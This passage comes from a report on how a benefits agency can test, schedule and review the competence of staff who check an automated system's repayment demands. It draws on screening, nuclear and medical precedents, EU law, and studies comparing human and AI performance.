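The scores do not predict how readers perform in the clinic. The 552 readers in the study by Chen and colleagues recognised 90 percent of the cancers on average, but raised false alarms on 24 percent of the breasts without cancer. That rate would soon overwhelm a real screening service. Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "Laboratory" Effect*, also found that nine radiologists did better in the clinic than when they read mammograms in an experiment, which is the opposite of what research on rare targets would suggest.

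It is hard to establish whether PERFORMS improves cancer detection, because nearly all readers in the programme take part and there is no similar group to compare them with. Its clearest benefit is that readers quickly learn which cancers they missed.

### US reactor operators

Nuclear reactor operators have the strictest schedule of the three professions. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), each operator must complete a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months, and then begin the next one. Operators must pass an annual operating test and a comprehensive written exam, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says takes place every two years.

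The written exam covers subjects such as reactor theory, instruments and emergency procedures. In the operating test, operators have to show that they understand the necessary actions and can carry them out. They can practise emergencies on a simulator that closely resembles their own plant. In the standard programme they rehearse some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including a failure in an automatic control system. A plant can replace this programme with one based on a job analysis if the NRC approves it.

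The requalification rule contains no pass mark. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training and proof of its completion before the operator returns to licensed duties. Programmes must also offer accelerated requalification to operators whose evaluations clearly show they need it.

To remain active, operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Those who fall short, even if they passed their last exam, must complete 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator before they resume their duties. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift.

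Parts of these rules may change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). But the 24-month limit seems well established, because the separate eCFR rules for newer types of reactor also include it.

Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of requalification on safety. Every licensed operator has to requalify, so there is no untested group for comparison, and serious accidents are too rare to show whether an annual test works better than one every two years.

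### What does not carry over

All three professions can build tests with known answers, because the airport's software puts the gun in the image, a laboratory has confirmed the tumour, and the instructor chooses the fault in the simulator. The agency can build nearly the same kind of test for repayment demands.

Many other decisions have no known correct answer to check the overseer against. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have, and a loan that later defaults may still have been a sensible decision. In welfare, two experienced officers can disagree about whether a parent had a good reason to miss an appointment. A deployer can still test the factual parts of such decisions, such as whether the overseer noticed a wrong date of birth. For the parts that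 depend on judgment, it can assess the overseer's reasons but cannot calculate a detection rate.

Overseers also take longer per case than screeners. In six hours, a screener could practise on more than 2,000 images at ten seconds each, while an overseer at the agency could finish 30 files. The agency therefore needs to choose its practice files more carefully, and it cannot cover hundreds of variations of each error.

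Comparison with peers works less well in a small team than in PERFORMS, which can compare a reader with hundreds of others. In a team of 14, somebody always comes last, even if all of them are good, and if they all miss the same problems, the comparison won't reveal it. The agency should either use a fixed standard or share test cases with other agencies that use the same software.

Airports and nuclear plants also answer to an outside authority that can bar someone from the work. Most overseers of automated decisions are not subject to one, so the deployer has to enforce the review schedule itself, even when it is short of staff.

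### Evidence that skill fades with automation

Overseers may lose their skills when a system does most of the work, which makes regular tests more important. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

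The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. During the later period, the centres did examinations both with and without AI, and the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI. This made it harder for doctors to reserve the AI for difficult patients.

| Period | Examinations | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
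|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, about a fifth of its earlier level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

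Critics have questioned whether the AI caused the fall. The study compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to use AI and others not to, so other changes between the periods could have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that the extra workload may have tired the doctors. It also seems surprising that such experienced doctors would lose a skill within three months.

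The figures for examinations with AI give the critics some support. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or healthier patients in the second period would explain both this fall and the one in unaided examinations, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The study is a good reason to measure unaided skill, but too weak a basis for predicting how much skill overseers of benefits systems will lose.

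Two older studies cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) help to identify the skills most at risk. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (1998) and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

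An overseer's work is almost entirely mental. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers people who review AI-built software, recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular measurement of how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. The agency can do both with its unaided test. If 14 overseers each solve 20 files a year without the system, the agency will have 280 results a year. A fall in the team's score from 85 to 75 percent would clearly exceed chance variation, provided the files were equally hard. A fall of 6 points, as in the colonoscopy study, might not, so the agency should follow the results over several years.

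### A schedule for the benefits agency

No experiment has established the best interval for overseers of automated decisions, but the agency can estimate how many more errors a longer interval would let through if an overseer's skill declined. An overseer sees about 330 wrong demands in a working year of 220 days. If the overseer's detection rate dropped from 80 to 60 percent just after an annual test, about 66 more wrong demands would go out before the next test. A full test every six months would halve that number.

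The full test takes each overseer about 25 hours: 20 for the 100 seeded cases, 4 for the 20 unaided files and 1 for the knowledge test. For 14 overseers, that is 350 hours. The agency could reasonably give the full test once a year, as nuclear plants do with their operating test, and a shorter check halfway through the year, as airports do.

| When | What the agency does | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
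| Before first duty | Full test, with the unaided files before the overseer first uses the system | Initial certification of screeners |
| Every six months | Review of ten hidden seeded cases and a sample of real decisions | Six-monthly evaluation of screeners |
| Every year | Full test with new cases | Annual operating test for reactor operators |
| Before a major update goes live | Practice files with the new version's likely errors, then a short test | Reactor operators must know about changes to their plant |
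| After three months away | 20 test files and 40 hours with a second overseer | 40 supervised hours for reactor operators |
| After six months away | Full test, then 40 hours with a second overseer | Retraining of some airport security staff after six months |
| After a serious error | Analysis of the case, then a test on that type of error | Accelerated requalification of reactor operators |

**The six-monthly check.** An overseer who receives one hidden seeded case every 11 working days will have had ten in half a year. That is too few to justify failing anyone, but enough to justify giving the full test early. If the agency retested everyone who caught six or fewer, it would retest 62 percent of overseers whose true detection rate is 60 percent, but only 12 percent of those whose true rate is 80 percent.

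Overseers need a test after a major update, meaning one that changes the data the system uses, the threshold for a demand, the kinds of error the system makes or what overseers see on the screen. A correction to the wording of a letter does not require a test. The agency also has to replace seeded cases with errors the new version no longer makes, or overseers will practise for the old system. The agency cannot foresee every new error, so a second person should recheck a random sample of demands during the first weeks, and the agency should add any new errors to the test.

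The three-month and six-month limits on absence are borrowed from work that differs from the agency's. The three-month limit follows the quarterly minimum for reactor operators, and the six-month limit comes from the UK version of the aviation rules, where it applies to security staff other than X-ray operators. The agency should count time away from oversight, not only time away from the office, because a manager who checks demands only when colleagues are on holiday may have been at work all year and still be out of practice.

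**Serious errors.** A single missed error cannot trigger a review, because even a team that caught 80 percent of wrong demands would then need four reviews a day. The agency could instead hold a review after an error that caused serious harm, such as a family losing its home, or after repeated misses of the same kind. The EDPS checklist recommends analyzing the underlying causes of failures rather than looking for a scapegoat. The agency should therefore first check whether the file contained the evidence and whether the overseer had time to read it. Testing the overseer would not reveal, for example, that a letter was missing from the file.

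A team of 14 is too small for this schedule. It has 84 productive hours a day and needs 80 for the demands, which leaves 4 a day, or 880 over 220 days. The monthly checks of cases without a demand take 672 of those, leaving 208 for annual tests that need 350. The agency must add a fifteenth overseer or issue slightly fewer demands, and should decide which before the first test is due.

After two or three years, the agency will have its own evidence about how often to test. If hardly anyone's results have declined between annual tests of equal difficulty, the agency could extend the interval for experienced overseers and keep the six-monthly check. If many overseers pass one year and clearly fail the next, a year is too long.

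## Carrying out the review and acting on the result

The benefits agency now has a test and a timetable, but it still needs a procedure for using them. Whether overseers and claimants can trust the result depends on that procedure. The example below follows a fictional overseer, Irena, through her annual review.

### One review from notice to outcome

Four weeks before the test, the agency writes to Irena. The letter gives the dates, the abilities the test covers, the pass marks, the assessor's name and the consequences of each result. It also explains how to ask for an adjustment and how to challenge the outcome, but it does not describe the cases.

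The assessor works in internal audit and does not report to Irena's manager. He has collected 100 seeded cases and 20 unaided files, and two experts have decided each one independently. At 12 minutes a file, this takes each expert 24 hours, or 48 hours in total for one set. The agency prepares two sets because its 14 overseers cannot all leave their work in the same week, and those assessed first may discuss the cases with the others.

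The test takes 25 hours, spread over five days within two weeks. Irena passes the knowledge test and solves 18 of the 20 unaided files. On the seeded cases, she overrides 6 of the 80 correct demands, within the limit of 8, but catches only 14 of the 20 wrong ones, below the pass mark of 16. She finds 13 of the 16 errors in tax records and unevenly earned income, but only one of the four missing letters.

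The assessor also rechecks a sample of her real decisions, and a second assessor repeats part of this work, including decisions in which the first found nothing wrong. The US Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which pays disability compensation to former members of the armed forces, did not recheck reviews that found no errors. When its specialists found an error in a claims decision, a colleague checked whether the criticism was justified. This could protect staff from unfair criticism, but it could not catch errors the specialists had missed. The VA inspector general's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) estimates that 35 percent of 28,400 reviews from the summer of 2018 had missed errors.

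Two weeks after the test, the assessor meets Irena. He tells her both rates, the range of true detection rates compatible with her score (48 to 85 percent), her results for each type of error and what happens next. She may look through the files she got wrong but may not copy them. Her manager learns the outcome and what Irena needs to practise.

Irena has ten working days to challenge the result. She reports that in one case the archive showed an error message instead of the claimant's letter. A benefits lawyer, an overseer from another agency and an auditor who took no part in the test decide the challenge. Her manager is excluded, again because of what happened at the VBA, where regional office managers decided such challenges. VA OIG estimated that the managers had wrongly overturned the reviewers' findings in 430 of 870 contested reviews. VA OIG's *The Office of Field Operations Did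 Not Adequately Oversee Quality Assurance Program* (2021) explains that overturning a finding of error raises the employee's accuracy rate. A manager who wants good figures therefore has a reason to agree with the employee.

The panel finds that the letter opened on the experts' computers but not on the overseers', and that 13 of the 14 overseers missed the case. It removes the case from everyone's test. Experts had estimated that a borderline overseer would catch this error 60 percent of the time, so the pass mark falls from 16 to 15.4. Irena's score of 14 out of 19 is still too low. The decision comes about eleven weeks after the first letter. The agency could have avoided the dispute by opening every file on an overseer's computer beforehand.

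### Choosing the assessor

| Assessor | Independence | Knowledge of the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Low, because the team's results reflect on the manager | Knows the conditions, but may no longer decide cases | Lowest |
| Peer | Limited, because colleagues may later assess each other | Best and most current | Takes time from checking demands |
| Separate quality team | Good, if it reports to someone else | Good, if its members still decide some cases | Permanent staff |
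| Outside auditor | Highest, unless the auditor hopes for another contract | Often weak on local rules and software | Highest per review |

The VBA chose a quality team and recommended one specialist for every ten staff who decide on disability ratings. At that ratio, the invented agency would need 1.4 posts. Its annual tests alone would take less staff time. Preparing two sets would take 96 hours, and marking, interviews and meetings would take perhaps 6 hours per overseer, for a total of 180 hours, or 30 working days. Planting hidden cases and rechecking real decisions would add to that total.

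Independent assessors can still miss errors. VBA specialists stopped reviewing staff in their own offices in January 2018, yet the 35 percent of reviews with missed errors came from the months after that change. VA OIG also found that feedback from a separate central team did not improve the quality of decisions. According to a VA OIG (2024) statement, the VBA had improved its reviews by 2024, but the inspector general was still finding weaknesses.

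The assessors therefore need to be tested too, and the agency can do this by giving them the seeded cases before they see the answers. Seniority is not a substitute for this test. The VBA regards the senior employee who authorises an award as the final check against errors, but the title of VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) indicates that one such employee inaccurately authorised thousands of decisions.

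Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop the expertise for oversight partly by working with and criticising each other, and that AI may weaken this by making them less likely to ask colleagues for advice. If a colleague's opinion could lead to Irena losing her post, she might stop asking that colleague about difficult files. The agency should use peers for practice and feedback, and leave the pass or fail decision to the assessor from internal audit. An outside auditor could examine the whole procedure every few years. The EDPS checklist includes independent audits that cover operators as well as the system.

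### Passing, practice, restriction and removal

The agency should set the consequences of each result before anyone takes the test, so that it cannot treat a popular overseer more leniently than a difficult one.

| Result on the seeded cases | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Catches at least 16 wrong demands and overrides at most 8 correct ones | The overseer continues and practises on his or her weakest type of error |
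| Catches 13 to 15, or overrides 9 to 12 correct ones | Targeted practice, a second overseer for the kind of file that caused trouble, and a retest within a month |
| Catches 12 or fewer, or overrides 13 or more correct ones | Targeted practice, a second overseer for every decision, and a retest within a month |
| Fails two retests | The overseer moves to other work and may apply again after further training |

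The stricter rule applies to an overseer who narrowly fails one measure and clearly fails the other. An overseer who does poorly on the unaided test or the knowledge test also practices and retakes that part.

The restrictions begin with the first result, because a weak overseer would let more wrong demands through while waiting for the retest. Rechecking all 30 daily decisions would take another overseer's whole day. Irena needs less support. If one demand in five concerns a claimant who writes letters, a colleague has to recheck six files a day, which takes 72 minutes.

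Retests mainly help good overseers who were unlucky. Suppose each test contains 20 wrong demands and practice doesn't improve detection. Someone with a true detection rate of 80 percent has a 63 percent chance of passing on the first attempt and a 95 percent chance of passing within three. For someone with a true rate of 60 percent, the chances are 5 and 15 percent. With ten attempts, the weaker overseer's chance would rise to 41 percent, so the number of retests should be limited.

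Removal from oversight should not mean dismissal, since a person who misses errors on a screen may be an excellent caseworker. A manager outside the team should decide on removal after checking that the person had enough time, working software and the promised practice. Deliberate misconduct, such as signing demands without opening the files, belongs in the ordinary disciplinary procedure.

### Telling a weak overseer from a faulty system

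An overseer's score also depends on the software, the screen and the number of files. The pattern of errors across the team helps separate these causes.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most overseers miss the same case | Missing evidence, an ambiguous file or a wrong answer key | Open the file on an overseer's screen and have a third expert decide it |
| One overseer repeatedly misses errors that colleagues catch | A gap in that person's knowledge or habits | Interview the overseer and try more files of the same type |
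| Most do well unaided but poorly when they see the system's figure | The screen design or the training | Let half the team see the payslips before the figure |
| The whole team gets worse after an update | New kinds of error, or a changed screen | Compare the errors missed before and after the update |
| Overseers do well in the test but poorly at work | Caseload, rare errors or pressure from managers | Compare decisions on quiet and busy days, and interview the team |

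Thirteen of the 14 overseers failed to find the missing letter, which fits the top row. If each had a 60 percent chance of catching the error, 13 or more would miss it only about once in 17,000 tests. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If one trainer had taught them all the same mistake, the result could look the same, but the agency would still have to correct the training rather than Irena.

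The evidence about Irena herself is weaker than it looks. Without the faulty case, she found one of three missing letters. An overseer with a 60 percent chance of finding each missing letter would still find at most one of the three about 35 percent of the time. Practice takes little time, so the agency can offer it on this evidence. It should give her another ten cases of the same type before it records a weakness in her file.

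Automation bias also has causes outside the overseer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Context can matter in overrides too. At the American veterans' benefits system, claims processors had overridden results in the software that guides them through disability ratings, but inspectors did not blame them alone, FedScoop reported. Retraining the processors would not have solved two other problems. No law or policy specified what a justification for an override should contain, and managers and quality teams did not use the software's review tools, which some staff did not know existed.

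### How a review goes wrong

If the agency reuses test cases, overseers will eventually recognise them. Their scores will then rise on reused cases but not on new ones, and those who take the test late will do better than those who go first. If the team catches 126 of 140 errors in reused files but only 84 of 140 in equally difficult new ones, the agency should discard the reused files. It should not accuse anyone of cheating, because people can remember a striking case without meaning to.

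Override records can also show signs of a quota. With 600 demands a month and an error rate of 5 percent, an overseer would meet about 30 wrong demands, but chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about five. Someone who reports almost exactly 30 overrides every month may therefore be working to a quota. A team may be doing the same if its overrides cluster in the last days of the month, particularly if a second check finds that many of the overridden demands were correct.

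Tests can also reward haste. Recording speed helps an agency find slow screens and overloaded staff, but overseers who get credit for speed will spend less time on long files. An agency can recognize this problem when quick overseers receive the best ratings while the errors they miss are concentrated in the longest files. VBA specialists had to complete an average of ten weighted reviews a day. The inspector general did not name this quota as the cause of the missed errors, but did find that the specialists' own performance reviews failed to promote competence. The invented agency should record time but give no credit for finishing a case in less than the 12 minutes allowed.

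Staff may also keep difficult work away from the assessor. VA OIG (2016) investigated a complaint that employees in San Diego had finished claims during overtime to avoid reviews, and that managers had altered results. It substantiated neither allegation. Still, an agency can remove the opportunity to use overtime this way by sampling work from all hours.

A review can fail because managers use it to find people to blame, and this failure is the hardest to see in the figures. Overseers stop reporting their own mistakes, override the system less often after a colleague is punished, and dispute every mark they lose. In its error reports, the agency always recommends more training for the overseer and never a change to the software.

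### The moral crumple zone and root-cause analysis

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes this kind of blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

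One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which was reported in early headlines as human error. Operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they believed the system held too much. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank level they inferred it from was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that started the accident.

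Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. The manufacturer knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how the pilot and the autopilot work together, so if the autopilot has met its standard, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's.

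Not every accident follows this pattern. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the operators could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of the accidents. She relies on a few prominent cases and their press coverage, mostly American, so her argument does not show how often operators take undeserved blame. The operators and pilots who were blamed had also made real mistakes.

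A competence review could itself create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the supplier has certified the software, Irena has passed her test, and a wrong demand then ruins a family. Management can argue that the software met its standard and Irena was competent, so the error must be hers. This would repeat the gap in the autopilot's certification, unless she was tested with the actual software, screen and caseload.

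The EDPS wants such a failure to trigger a root-cause analysis instead of blame. If a controller misses an alarm, investigators should ask why the system produced more alarms than anyone could manage, as well as why the controller didn't react. In the ruined family's case, the agency would check the file, Irena's workload, whether she could open the payslips, and whether her practice had covered this error. It could then add the original file, under another name, to the work of three colleagues without telling them. If two of them also accept the demand, a lack of competence on Irena's part is unlikely to be the cause. The EDPS also recommends using the lessons in later training.

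### Institutionalised distrust

Assessors and managers have interests and blind spots too. In 2023 the legal scholar Laux proposed "institutionalised distrust", drawing on democratic theory. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may fail or abuse their power, and using elections, courts and other checks to guard against this. The EDPS summarises his proposal for human oversight as six principles: written justification for using the system, limited terms or rotation for supervisors, collective decisions, narrow mandates, accountability in court, and transparency, including publishing the results of human oversight tests.

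The agency has already done some of this by letting a panel of three decide Irena's challenge. It could also replace its assessor every three years, bar assessors from setting targets for the demands they help to check, and publish the team's results.

Each measure has a drawback. A new assessor needs months to learn the benefit rules and the software, so the previous one should stay on for part of that time. Having three people spend two hours on a challenge takes six hours of work, and the three may share the same prejudice. Publishing results makes poor ones harder to hide but gives the agency a reason to set easier tests, so it should also publish the score expected of a borderline overseer. For a team of 14, it should publish only team totals, such as 220 of 280 wrong demands caught, because colleagues could easily identify individuals from more detailed figures.

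The EDPS warns that the approach may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Three panel members who all believe claimants usually cheat will not correct one another. Laux describes his principles as scaffolding for local arrangements, not a guarantee of safe systems. For the agency, the independent panel and published team results seem worth their modest cost. Rotation is harder to justify if only one or two people have the knowledge to assess.

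### The overseer's own rights

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Irena can therefore ask for a copy of both, subject to some exceptions. She cannot use the right of correction to change a wrong answer. The right of access does not cover the exam questions themselves, so the agency can usually keep its test cases secret.

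The agency must tell overseers what it records about them, including their results on hidden seeded cases, why it records this and how long it keeps it. It should not rely on their consent, because an employee can hardly refuse an employer freely. The seeded cases come from real claimants' files, so names and other identifying details must be removed before an assessor uses the cases.

Duties to consult worker representatives vary between countries and between public and private employers. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' performance, and staff councils in the federal administration have similar rights. Consulting representatives early is useful even where it is not required, because they may know about pressures that overseers would not mention to an assessor.

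EU employment law also requires reasonable accommodation for disabled workers unless it would place a disproportionate burden on the employer. An overseer with impaired vision may need letters that screen-reading software can read and 15 minutes for each file. The agency should make the same changes in the test and in the job, where the daily limit would fall from 30 files to 24. The standard for catching errors can stay the same, because claimants need the same protection whoever checks their file.

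Software that scores overseers may itself be high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses, quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, includes AI intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. An AI tool that rates each overseer from the override log closely fits that description. A spreadsheet that calculates the share of planted errors an overseer caught is not AI, so this category does not cover it.

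Letting a manager make the final decision would not take the system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding it. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how a manager evaluates workers. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, among others, are exempt, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and automated scoring of work performance is normally profiling.

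From December 2027, an agency that uses such a tool would have to inform the overseers and their representatives in advance and assign a competent person to oversee the tool. It would then need to review that person's competence too. Employment law can apply sooner, and Faegre Drinker warns of legal risks where AI outputs influence performance management or dismissal. The agency has 14 people to assess, so it is better off with the spreadsheet.

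### What to record in the impact assessment

Levitina argues that the GDPR's data protection impact assessment should also cover the people who review decisions, with the requirements they must meet and a review of their performance. The agency could prepare it together with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and record:

- the job description, the competency matrix and the number of cases per overseer;
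- who prepares the tests, who assesses and to whom they report;
- the types of error in the test, the pass marks and the reasons for them;
- the team's detection and false override rates, with the number of cases behind them;
- how many overseers needed practice, restricted duties or removal;
- how many challenges the panel received and upheld;
- faults that the tests revealed in the software, screen or caseload, with the person responsible for each repair and the date of completion;
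- the data the agency keeps about overseers, who can see it and when it will be deleted.

Individual scores belong in personnel files rather than in the assessment, parts of which a deployer may have to publish. The entry on repairs needs regular attention. VA OIG estimated that VBA staff had never corrected 810 of 4,400 errors reviewers had identified, and reported that nobody had a process for confirming the corrections. In Irena's case, the agency should not close the entry about the archive until someone has opened the letter on an overseer's screen.

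## Checking whether the overseers improve decisions

To find out whether claimants are better off because Irena and her colleagues check demands, the agency has to compare decisions made with overseers to decisions made without them. Irena's review measures only how well she recognises wrong demands. A team can pass every test and still cancel so many correct demands that it does more harm than good, or catch mainly errors that claimants would have cleared up with a phone call.

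### Comparing the system, the people and the two together

The most informative design is a trial in which software assigns files to overseers at random. Some overseers see the system's demand, as usual. Others see only the payslips, letters and tax record, and work out whether the claimant owes the money. Without random assignment, managers might send the hardest files to their best people. Comparing the months before and after a change provides weaker evidence, because something else may change at the same time, as critics of the Polish colonoscopy study pointed out.

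The agency can measure how well the system performs on its own without sending out unchecked demands, because the log already contains the system's output for every file. Two experts determine the right answer before any letter goes out, and ask the claimant for missing documents if necessary.

Suppose each arrangement handles 400 demands, of which 20 are wrong. The overseers who see the demand perform as overseer A did in the test, catching 70 percent of wrong demands and overriding 10 percent of correct ones. The figures for people alone are invented. The last column counts ten points for each wrong demand sent and one for each correct demand cancelled, the weights the agency used to calculate A's ideal threshold.

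| | Wrong demands sent | Correct demands cancelled | Harm points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| People alone | 4 | 50 | 90 |
| Both together | 6 | 38 | 98 |

The overseers halve the harm the system would do alone. People who never saw the system's figure did slightly better, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If a larger trial confirmed it, the agency could hide the system's figure until the overseer had worked out the amount. The agency would still need the system to choose the files, since people working alone would not have known which 400 to open. To find out whether it needs the system at all, the agency would have to start from a random sample of all claimants.

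Detecting a large effect does not require a huge trial. If overseers cut the share of wrong demands from 5 percent to 1.5 percent, a trial with 400 files in each of two groups would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The experts' work is the main expense. Two experts who each spend 12 minutes per file on all 800 files need 320 hours, the time the whole team spends on checking in four days.

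Blind re-decision takes less work because it uses decisions the overseers have already made. An expert re-decides a random sample of closed files without seeing the system's figure or the overseer's decision, since either could influence the answer. The agency then compares the three results and counts how often the overseer corrected the system's error and how often they changed a correct output to a wrong one. This shows what the overseers add to the system, but not how they would have decided without it. The expert may also repeat the overseer's mistake if the file is missing evidence, such as a payslip.

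Neither design shows what happens to claimants afterwards. An agency that already issues more demands than its staff can check could choose by lottery which ones to check. A year later, it could compare refunds, successful appeals and rent arrears between claimants whose demands were checked and those whose demands were not. An agency should not create a staff shortage to run a trial.

The agency should also compare results for different groups of claimants, because an overall total can hide the kind of bias the Joint Research Centre's experiment found.

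### How harmful a wrong demand has to be

Overseers who stop errors also make some, so their value depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. They do more good than harm if a wrong demand is more harmful than a wrongly cancelled one by at least this factor:

break-even ratio = correct demands cancelled ÷ wrong demands stopped

| | Wrong demands stopped per day | Correct demands cancelled per day | Break-even ratio |
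|---|---|---|---|
| Team with A's rates | 14 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Team with B's rates | 18 | 152 | 8.4 |
| Replacing A's rates with B's | 4 more | 114 more | 28.5 |

If a wrong demand does less than 2.7 times the harm of a wrongly cancelled one, the agency would do better with no overseers than with either team. Team A's rates are best between 2.7 and 28.5 times, and team B's are best above that. Team B's rates are better than having no overseers only above 8.4 times.

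The agency therefore doesn't need an exact ratio, only to decide whether the ratio lies clearly inside one of these ranges. It should ask claimants' representatives as well as its finance department, and should decide before the trial so that it can't pick whichever ratio makes its overseers look useful.

The ratio also depends on what a cancellation involves. Many unnecessary holds may be acceptable if the overseer only holds a doubtful demand for a week and asks for payslips, because a mistake then does little harm. If cancelling writes off the debt for good, each mistake costs taxpayers the full sum.

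Overseers become harder to justify as the system makes fewer errors. If only 2 of the 400 demands were wrong, a team with A's rates would stop an average of 1.4 wrong demands and cancel about 40 correct ones. The break-even ratio would rise from 2.7 to about 28, even with equally skilled overseers. The agency should therefore repeat the calculation after every major update to the system.

All these figures use test rates. If A overrides less readily at work, as people tend to do when errors are rare, the team might stop 10 wrong demands a day and cancel 14 correct ones. At a ratio of ten, the daily gain would fall from 102 points to fewer than 90. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff. The team spends 80 hours a day checking, or 5.7 hours for each of the 14 wrong demands it stops at test rates.

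### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something showed gains.

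Two years later, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. They pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

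The figures are differences in standard deviations. In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. A deployer that compares its staff only with their own earlier performance could therefore report an improvement even when the system alone would have done better.

There is less evidence for the shortfall than for the improvement, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it does not cover software like the benefits agency's. The experiments also involved many kinds of joint work besides checking outputs.

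An experiment's result also depends on how it scores mistakes. An experiment that measured only accuracy would record a loss for a team with A's rates, even though the team halves the harm at a ratio of ten. An agency can't determine from either average whether to employ overseers, but both are good reason not to assume that adding a person helps.

In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better, by both comparisons, when the two handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

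### Green's critique and the replies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches to oversight, none of which he considers reliable.

Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, but agencies can avoid these restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Other policies let officials depart from the algorithm, but officials often do so badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A third group of policies calls for "meaningful" oversight by people who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. According to Green, officials can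 usually disagree already, explanations can make them trust wrong outputs more, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

Green concludes from this that oversight rules can do harm. They give the public a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to frontline staff who have little control over it. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. The court thus relied on judges to correct the score's errors, but Green thinks the evidence gives little reason to expect that they will.

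Green asks agencies for evidence in advance and argues that they should improve or stop using any algorithm that officials would have to override often. He does not want governments to abandon oversight or stop using algorithms altogether.

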